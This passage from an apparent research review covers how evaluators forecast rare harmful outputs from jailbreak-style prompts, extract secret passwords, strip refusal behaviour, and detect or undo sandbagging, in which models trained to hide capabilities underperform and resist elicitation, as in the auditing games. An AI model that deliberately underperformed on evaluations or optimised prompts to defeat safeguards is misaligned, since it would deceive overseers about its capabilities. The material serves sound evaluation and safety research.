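For their main test, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, all from the same instruction. The researchers removed prompts that contained a key word from the answer, so that a prompt could not supply the information itself. For each remaining prompt, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model of each.

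They then split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. From each evaluation set they forecast the highest elicitation probability in the corresponding deployment set, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which assumes that $-\ln p$ is log-normally distributed.

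The average absolute error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal baseline. The straight-line method underestimated the true maximum 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over all the settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, yet the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method was therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Average error was lower with larger evaluation sets. It was between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 prompts, and reached 2.3 with 100.

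The straight-line method beat the baseline by a wider margin when Jones and colleagues forecast how common dangerous prompts would be. They set a threshold, such as a 50% chance of producing a key word from the answer, and estimated the share of prompts above it in cases where an evaluation set would contain fewer than one such prompt on average. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the straight-line method was off by a factor of about 6 on average. The baseline was off by a factor of about 11,000, because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes an enormous error in the number of prompts above the threshold.

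The probability of one specific sentence is convenient to measure but misses outputs that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the average error in the forecast maximum was 0.17 powers of ten. Assuming that the highest rate in the evaluation set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47. These smaller errors partly reflect higher success rates, since there is less room for error in powers of ten when the true value is, for example, 50%.

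### Measuring rates that are nearly zero

The method works only if some prompts have produced successes. A prompt with no observed successes has an estimated rate of 0 and a score of minus infinity, so evaluators can't use it to fit a line. In the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues increased the number of outputs per prompt to 500 whenever fewer than ten prompts had produced a success. The evaluators in the web-server example, with 300 failures and no successes, would have no tail to extrapolate.

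In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure such rates with less computation. They first showed that checking a single output per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

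To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, they used importance sampling. They made an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, by partly removing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They sampled outputs from the copy and then corrected for the fact that it produces harmful outputs too often:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

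Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the sampled outputs, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a second model classifies the output as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 200 of 500 outputs are harmful, and each is 4,000 times as probable under the altered copy as under the original. The estimate is then $0.4/4{,}000$, or 0.0001. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original would contain no harmful output about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reported that their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates.

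This works for refusals because researchers already know how to make a model refuse less. To apply it to a difficult break-in, evaluators would need a version of the model that succeeds at break-ins more often, and finding one is much the same problem as eliciting the capability.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much wording matters, using xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant as attacks, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. For one request, the estimated probability for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst paraphrase. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful output within 100 samples for 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst paraphrase of each.

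They then tried to predict the risk from unseen prompts. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of evaluation prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$. The predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They reported that this gave a reliable approximation at several thresholds. However, the test was fairly easy because they split the data by paraphrase. Each request had 25 paraphrases, each with a 30% chance of going into the evaluation set, so practically every request would have had at least one paraphrase in that set. The "unseen" prompts were therefore new wordings of requests that the evaluation already covered.

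The formula also doesn't extend the tail beyond the rates in the evaluation set. If no evaluation prompt has a rate above $\tau$, $F(\tau) = 1$ and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. Angell and colleagues suggested that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which do extend the tail, but they did not test the combination.

Other researchers have since developed more ways to measure rare events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort toward partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation to a model's internal activity.

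In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's responses, so their method also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts from a fixed random source and move toward more extreme behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts pass the first stage, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive outputs, and their estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. They described the probability as a property of the model together with that source, and warned against treating it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

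### When the tail changes shape

A forecast from tested prompts needs three assumptions. The new prompts must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, the people who write them must not adapt to the model's responses, and the tail must keep its shape beyond the tested range. The third can fail even when the other two hold.

Suppose that in the worked example one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that always succeeds. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. The evaluators would then fit their line only to ordinary prompts and forecast a maximum success rate of 2% among 100,000 prompts. About ten of those 100,000 would succeed every time, and no analysis of the ordinary prompts would reveal the error.

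In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed this problem and tested the straight-line method on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts made from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

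This is a severe test, because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used and the figures are for the worst deployment sizes. But using more prompts did not remove the problem. In a separate analysis of offensive first words, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of reply length and toxicity were too high on average at all three sizes, possibly because these scores have a ceiling, so the true tail flattens while the line keeps rising. The direction of the error depends on the behaviour and the sample size, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a standard margin.

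### New sources of prompts and new strategies

The experiments by Jones and colleagues satisfied the first two assumptions by design. All the prompts for a question came from one model following one instruction, and none depended on how the target model had responded to earlier ones. Jones and colleagues said that they had not studied shifts in the distribution, and that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

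In one experiment, they compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that the tail depends on which model writes the prompts. In an example they plotted, Sonnet's prompts had a higher maximum, and it rose faster as the number of prompts grew. A line fitted to Haiku's prompts would not have fit Sonnet's, so they needed an evaluation set from each model to decide which should write prompts on a fixed budget. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

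Schwarzer and Niekum measured how forecast error changes when the new prompts come from a different source than the tested ones. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password with instructions never to reveal it, then calculated the probability that various prompts would extract the password. When the tested and new prompts came from the same mixture of five families, the average squared error was 3.08, or a miss of about 1.8 powers of ten. When they fitted the forecast to the mildest family and applied it to the other four, the error rose to 13.83, or about 3.7 powers of ten. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

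The new families included a few prompts from an automated search that repeatedly edits the end of a prompt to make the password more likely. Prompts in the mildest family never had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, while prompts from the automated search had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords.

A skilled person can search in a similar way. In the worked example, the best of 100,000 randomly generated prompts is expected to work 2% of the time. A searcher can start with the prompt that works 0.1% of the time, try small changes, keep those that help and repeat. The resulting prompts are not independent draws from the evaluators' source, so the number of prompts the searcher tries is a poor guide to where they fall on the evaluators' line. Angell and colleagues note that estimates of small success rates that take little compute could guide this kind of search.

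A new scaffold can make the old scores inaccurate even if people keep using exactly the same prompts. The evaluators measured each prompt's success rate with one scaffold, and a better one can raise all the rates at once. In the web-server case, a scaffold that returns error messages might turn a prompt that almost never works into one that works half the time.

Fine-tuning has the same effect because elicitation probabilities depend on the model's parameters. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude with a small amount of further training. They were making the model safer, but someone who wanted the password could train it to make a leak more likely.

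The forecast therefore covers only more draws from a source the evaluators have already sampled, with the same model and scaffold. It still provides more than a bound on the average success rate does. The number of draws to allow for depends on the resources of the person the evaluators are worried about.

### Proposed remedies

Jones and colleagues hoped that for many kinds of risk, past queries would be representative of future ones. A developer could then build evaluation sets from earlier usage or a small trial release. They acknowledged that this does not account for changes over time. They also proposed running the forecast during deployment. The developer could use the highest elicitation probability so far to judge how close the model was to producing the behaviour, and keep updating the line as new kinds of prompts arrived. This only works where the developer can see the prompts,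 so it doesn't cover copies of the model that other people run on their own computers.

If the evaluators know roughly how the new source differs from the old one, they can adjust the forecast. Suppose prompts above any high score are at most $\rho$ times as common in use as in testing. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the highest score expected from $n$ prompts in use is then no greater than that expected from $\rho n$ test prompts. With $\rho = 10$, evaluators in the worked example would use the forecast for 1,000,000 prompts instead of 100,000, raising it from 2% to 5%. This adjustment would not remove the error in the fitted line. The evaluators would also need evidence for $\rho$, and general similarity between the two sources isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be extremely close by standard measures and still have very different maximum scores once the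 number of prompts is large enough. If the new source contains successful prompts that the old one never produces, there may be no value of $\rho$ large enough.

They mainly proposed changing the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small part for fitting the line and a large part for checking it, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, the average squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60. The improvement was similar when the fitting and checking prompts came from different families, but the training included examples from both. They did not test an unanticipated shift. The method also would not restrict someone who has a copy of the original parameters or who fine-tunes the model again.

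Evaluators could also look for the best strategy directly, by optimising prompts or fine-tuning the model. Jones and colleagues objected that an optimiser can miss a behaviour if it searches the wrong kinds of prompt or gets stuck, and that it can find examples too rare to come up in practice. They recommended weighing the assumptions behind optimisation against those behind forecasting. The objection about rare examples makes sense for accidental failures among ordinary users, but it is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can run the same optimiser to find such examples.

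## Experiments with capabilities known to be present

Researchers can build a positive control, a model known to have the capability being tested. One kind is the password-locked model, which is trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a secret string. Researchers measure its full ability by supplying the password, then test which elicitation strategies recover that ability without it. Every failure is a false negative, because the model is known to have the capability.

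### Recovery from a few demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this design because researchers knew of too few elicitation failures in ordinary models to study them systematically. They built locked models for five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy task of applying simple functions to short lists of numbers. Without the password, the models performed like much weaker ones. For code, mathematics and explaining mistakes, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1 billion.

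They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, many of them written by GPT-4, without using the password. On tasks with long written answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because a full solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

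Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations did not always recover the full hidden ability. On the task of explaining mistakes, the fine-tuned models still performed well below the level they reached with the password. The gap nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose ability the researchers had hidden. Ordinary evaluators can't get such demonstrations, because they are still trying to elicit that ability.

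Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. When the researchers used solutions written by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their full ability, and adding more of these solutions did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argued that their result weakens the conclusions that such a test can support. The problem gets worse as models improve, because evaluators find it harder to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

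Evaluators may also have demonstrations for only some of the problems they care about. In mathematics, training on one category of problem or one level of difficulty worked as well as training on all. On MMLU, success varied with the subject of the demonstrations. Training on one subject recovered some performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a field in which the model's performance had not been hidden were not very effective. This matters for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators might prefer to train on harmless tasks and hope that the effect carries over.

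### Rewards instead of demonstrations

People who can't write a good solution can often recognise one, for example by running the code. They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, each of 50 rounds produced 640 answers and trained the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model behaved like a small model with very weak mathematical ability and rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

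Reinforcement learning from the model's own answers is least reliable when the starting success rate is very low, which is also when ordinary trials are most likely to produce only failures. If the locked model gets one answer in 1,000 right, a round of 640 has a 47% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it gets one in a million right, all 32,000 answers from the 50 rounds have only about a 3% chance of containing one. When every answer in a round is wrong, the "best" 64 are a random selection of wrong answers. This calculation is rough because real success rates differ between problems and change during training.

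*Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a model that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning but regained its full performance after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning with weak rewards can work better together than separately. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, using models trained to underperform. According to a summary by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and fine-tuning alone was unreliable when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

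Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99% of full performance, even with a very weak supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Fine-tuning disrupts the model's habit of answering badly, so it gives some correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward. The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise, the model may do well during training and underperform again afterwards.

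### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of strategy on the same models. These included password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which were meant to be harder to unlock. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

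In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later measured how well various methods worked on both kinds of model. Each kind came in two versions, one built on a base model and one on a model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of four-option multiple-choice questions answered correctly after each method. Guessing would get about 25% right.

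| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
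| Training only selected attention heads (their own method) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the circuit-broken base model, prompting with five solved examples left accuracy close to guessing, while writing the first words of the model's answer raised it to 61%. Evaluators who had tried only solved examples would have seen almost no sign of the capability. On the circuit-broken instruct model, both prompting techniques left accuracy close to guessing, and the best method reached 39%. No method was best for all four models.

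The fine-tuning figures for the password-locked models are surprisingly low, given how well fine-tuning had worked for other researchers. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used too few demonstrations. They used four in their main experiments on other models and do not state the number for the password-locked models, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Niyigaba and colleagues were also promoting their own method, so they had less reason to get the most out of competing methods, although they tuned every method on the same set of questions.

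Fine-tuning on only a few demonstrations also gave very different results from one run to the next. Niyigaba and colleagues repeated it five times with Qwen3-32B, which they had instructed to answer incorrectly. With four demonstrations, its average score on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points; with sixteen, the average was 92% and the standard deviation was 1 point. One unsuccessful run with a few demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, even if fine-tuning recovers it on average.

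Prompting results also depended on the model. When models were told to answer incorrectly, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Random noise roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the same questions, but Le and colleagues found that it failed on all eleven password-locked models they tested. An evaluator who had checked either strategy on a model that had only been told to underperform could easily have overestimated how well it works elsewhere.

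### A failed family of strategies reconsidered

Le and colleagues also revisited the conclusion that activation steering fails. They measured the level of the model's internal activity along a certain direction when it answered honestly, then set the activity to that level while the model was locked, rather than adding a fixed amount. On three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, this closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy. On the eleven models that Le and colleagues built, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it closed 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. The earlier failures were real, but they applied to only one way of steering.

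Le and colleagues gradually moved one model's internal activity from its locked level to its honest level and measured accuracy along the way. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way across, and then levelled off. An evaluator who had tried only the first third of that range would have seen no improvement, and so no sign that pushing the method further would work. Early failures aren't always followed by a gradual rise that evaluators could extrapolate.

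The method is limited as an evaluation tool because Le and colleagues found the honest level by recording the password-locked models' activity with the password present. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need to elicit anything. They instead used a partly successful prompting technique as a stand-in for honest behaviour, which is closer to what an evaluator could do with an unfamiliar model. Le and colleagues' approach also did not restore coherent answers in circuit-broken models, though this result covers only the edits they tried.

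### Ten models and a team that did not know which were hiding something

In these experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic withheld that knowledge from the testers, which made the task more realistic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by underperforming on an evaluation. One team built the models, and another team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which evaluations.

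Five models were used in a trial game and five in a harder final game. In each game, three models were benign and two underperformed unless they received a password. An underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one evaluation, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The rules also barred benign models from scoring more than 5 points below the models they came from. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost a capability, so they had to treat a larger drop as possible concealment.

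The testers had 40 person-hours for the trial game. They could read transcripts and try prompts, but could not train the models. They caught one of the two underperforming models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

They did much worse in the final game. With 160 person-hours and still no training, they classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models as sandbagging and cleared Cedar, a model that underperformed on a broad range of tasks. Cedar was the only model they recommended deploying.

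The testers had relied mainly on prompts, including solved examples and sixteen system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. Cedar improved less with these prompts than some benign models did. Prompts unrelated to the task also raised some benign models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts. With so many combinations of prompt, model and task, the testers struggled to run enough trials for reliable statistics.

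The testers then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to an evaluation task, written by a stronger model, Claude Opus. The training recovered capabilities in Cedar that many hours of prompting had missed. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the testers raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. After training on a task, Cedar did better than it had with its password.

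This raised the number of correct classifications only to two out of five. The testers correctly cleared one of the benign models but kept their wrong verdicts on the other two. They also now missed the second underperforming model, Oak. Oak underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of computer-security exercises in which a model uses tools to find a hidden piece of text. The testers ran out of time before they could train any model on those exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

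### Training on a different task

The testers had hoped that training on one task would reveal hidden ability on others. This often worked for Cedar. Training on a demonstration of a science question raised its score by 17 points on the security exercises and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. The same approach had almost no effect on Oak. Training on a demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, raised Oak's score on those problems by 7 points but didn't improve its score on the security exercises.

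This fits the earlier results from Greenblatt and colleagues. In their successful transfers, the demonstrations came from part of the area where the model was hiding its ability, as they did for Cedar. Oak was hiding only one skill, so demonstrations of anything else came from outside that area. Evaluators who can't safely or practically train on the dangerous task should therefore be cautious about concluding that a model lacks the ability when training on substitutes changes nothing.

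Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise scores either, and performance on most tasks got worse. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden capabilities this way. They suggest that those studies often used training examples much closer to the evaluated tasks. A reader can't tell from a method's general name, such as "anti-refusal training", whether the version in a new evaluation closely resembles the one that worked before.

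### Recovering a capability and detecting concealment

In the auditing game, the testers had to recover models' abilities and separately judge whether a model had been concealing them. One demonstration of a hard science question raised a benign model's score by 10 points, but the testers still believed it was sandbagging. The unaltered model used for comparison also gained 10 points on some reasoning problems after seeing one demonstration. A rise after training shows that the earlier protocol did not get the highest score obtainable with training, but it doesn't show why.

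Training can also teach a skill that the model did not have. Most models won or drew nearly every game of noughts and crosses after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. Oak gained about 35 points from a demonstration of the security exercises but only 13 from its password, so its gain from training overstated how much it had been concealing. The testers also picked the stage of training with the highest score on the evaluation, which would tend to exaggerate gains for any model.

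If training teaches a model new skill, that skill is a source of error in judging whether the model was sandbagging. It isn't a problem for a claim about what people with fine-tuning access could achieve, because the score after training is the relevant one, wherever the skill came from. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing underperformance by training may be more practical than detecting it, and advised developers to train on the evaluated tasks.

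They acknowledged that this isn't always possible. Perhaps nobody can write an ideal demonstration of an open-ended research project, and demonstrations from another model can disrupt a model's normal reasoning.

### Planted and natural capabilities

Cedar shows that a model can fail with extensive prompting and still succeed with another elicitation method. The circuit-broken base model shows that many prompts can fail even when a different prompt would work. Neither example shows how often this happens in ordinary models. The researchers chose to make four of the ten models in the auditing games sandbag, so that proportion doesn't indicate how common sandbagging is elsewhere.

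The success rate of fine-tuning is also less certain than the word "consistently" in Taylor and colleagues' summary might suggest. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the evaluated task fully elicited all four sandbagging models. If those count as independent successes, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is 47%. The eleven models of Le and colleagues would give a lower limit of 76% if fine-tuning worked on every one. Both limits also assume that the models are a random sample of those that evaluators care about, which they aren't, because each team built its models in similar ways.

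Planted capabilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well with the password, which may have made the skill more accessible than it would be in an ordinary model. The locked models also made weak but real attempts at the tasks, which reinforcement learning could reinforce. A model with a natural hidden capability might never make a useful attempt.

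To test whether their locks were unusually shallow, the researchers locked some small models, with 18 million parameters, from the start of training on the toy task, and others only after the models had learned it. The first group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same performance, but fine-tuning eventually unlocked them too. This is some evidence that the main results do not depend entirely on adding the lock late. But a language model's knowledge of, say, computer security is far more complicated than the toy task's 32 simple functions.

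For prompting, the bias could go the other way. Cedar's builders were trying to defeat the testers, so the model may have resisted prompts much more than one that underperforms by accident. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether models that conceal abilities for their own reasons would be easier or harder to catch than theirs. Such a model might be easier to catch if it has to reason about when to underperform, or harder if it adapts to attempts to elicit its abilities.

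The experiments also leave out many ways a capability can go unnoticed. A password-locked model already has its capability in the sense defined earlier, because a short string is enough to bring it out. An ordinary model may need a better scaffold, more tools or lengthy training before it can do a task. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their test gives little indication of what such additions could achieve, so a strategy that recovers every password-locked capability could still miss capabilities that depend on them.

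## Re-tests that overturned low scores

When researchers plant a capability in a model, they know its full ability in advance, but nobody knows this for an ordinary model. The first sign that a score was too low usually comes when someone else tests the same model and gets better results, as early users of GPT-3 did by changing the prompt. Such re-tests show how large the elicitation gap can be in models that nobody trained to hide their capabilities.

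Re-tests that overturn low scores need careful reading because they often change several things at once. The new team may use a newer model, leave out tasks it considers broken, or count successes differently. Each of these can raise the score without better elicitation. A re-test measures the gain from elicitation only if the model, tasks and scoring stay the same. Even then, the gain is only a lower limit on the gap between the original score and what the model can do, since a third team might do better still.

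### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

In April 2024 Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could exploit software flaws by generating small programs with known flaws and asking each model for an input that would exploit them. In the buffer overflow tests, the input has to overflow the memory reserved for it and change a number stored nearby. A model gets half marks for changing the number and full marks for changing it to a value in the required range. In the memory corruption tests, the input has to crash the program.

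Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were some way from doing well on the benchmark and were unlikely, in their current state, to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, re-ran two of the test categories. They thought the original protocol made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model saw the program's source code and had to reply with only an answer, so it could not write out its reasoning or test its ideas. Their framework, Naptime, let the model make guesses, test them and look at the results, as a human researcher would. It could reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and inspect the program as it ran. Each attempt had up to 16 steps, and the software automatically checked whether it had succeeded. The model had several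 attempts at each task, and the best one counted.

Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption. Both new top scores came from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. The table gives its results in each set-up, with a dash where the researchers reported no figure.

| Set-up (GPT-4 Turbo) | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
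|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 5% | 16% | – |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 20% | – | – |
| Original prompt with better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 32% | 26% |
| Original prompt with better crash detection, 20 attempts | – | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 100% | 69% | 51% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

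The buffer overflow result is a large elicitation gain on one model. Extra attempts explain little of it, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% in 20 attempts with the original prompt and 71% in a single attempt with Naptime. With the original prompt, it never earned more than half marks in Glazunov and Brand's runs, so all 20 attempts at each task failed to find a complete solution. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, 20 failures put the success rate on a task below 14% with 95% confidence. With Naptime, the model found a complete solution to every task within ten attempts. The 14% bound could be correct for the original prompt, but it doesn't limit the success rate with Naptime.

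The memory corruption result is much harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% in the headline presumably belonged to another model. Glazunov and Brand also added a standard tool that makes a program crash reliably when it misuses memory. This alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt from 16% to 32%. The score rose because the test counted more of the model's answers as crashes, not because the answers improved.

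Many of the generated programs later turned out to have an unintended shortcut, because an unexpected character in the input was enough to crash them. With the shortcut removed, Naptime's score with 20 attempts fell from 76% to 55%. The original prompt scored 32% on the repaired programs with the same number of attempts and the same crash detection. The scaffold therefore added 23 percentage points, less than half of the 52-point gain in the headline figures. With one attempt each, it added only 6 points.

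The re-test overturned Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion about the benchmark, but not their wider judgement about cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to the daily work of security researchers. In their view, much of that work is finding where to look in a large system, while the test programs were small and always contained a flaw.

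### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF, the set of security exercises on which the model Oak hid its ability, has 100 tasks at about high-school level. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a system that solved 81 of 85 tasks. The paper cited three earlier results for comparison: 40 of 100 in the benchmark's original 2023 paper, 24 of 81 from Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2024, and 72 of 100 from EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools, in September 2024. DeepMind had taken its result as a sign of low cyber capability.

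The rise from 29% to 95% in nine months may not be entirely an elicitation gain, because the figures come from different models. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, and the original paper tested GPT-4. Palisade's system used GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview, a model built for longer reasoning, to write its plans.

The sets of tasks also differ. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because these relied on internet resources that no longer existed. They wrote that DeepMind had excluded the same 15 and seven more, which would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind's score is out of 81, so the two sets are hard to match exactly. This difference matters less than the change of model. Even if all 15 omitted tasks counted as failures, Palisade's system would have solved 81 of 100.

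Better evidence comes from Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o, which all used the same 85 tasks.

| Agent design | Attempts per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original benchmark's | 1 | 26 of 85 |
| Close to the original benchmark's | 10 | 43 of 85 |
| Model writes out its reasoning before each command | not stated with the result | 83% |
| The same, with more turns and a plan by GPT-4o | 5 | 79 of 85 |
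| The same, with the plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 of 85 |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the number of solved tasks by 17. The improved design then solved 36 more with five attempts, with GPT-4o doing all the planning. Switching to o1-preview, which makes the headline result hard to interpret, added only two.

In the early runs, the agent saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues later redesigned the agent, giving it the full history and longer results, installing software it had tried to use, and making it write its commands in a fixed format. They then altered one component of the final system at a time to find out which changes mattered. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the old way of reading the model's commands, four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, three fewer without the planning step, and three fewer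 without the extra software. It solved ten fewer when the smaller GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o.

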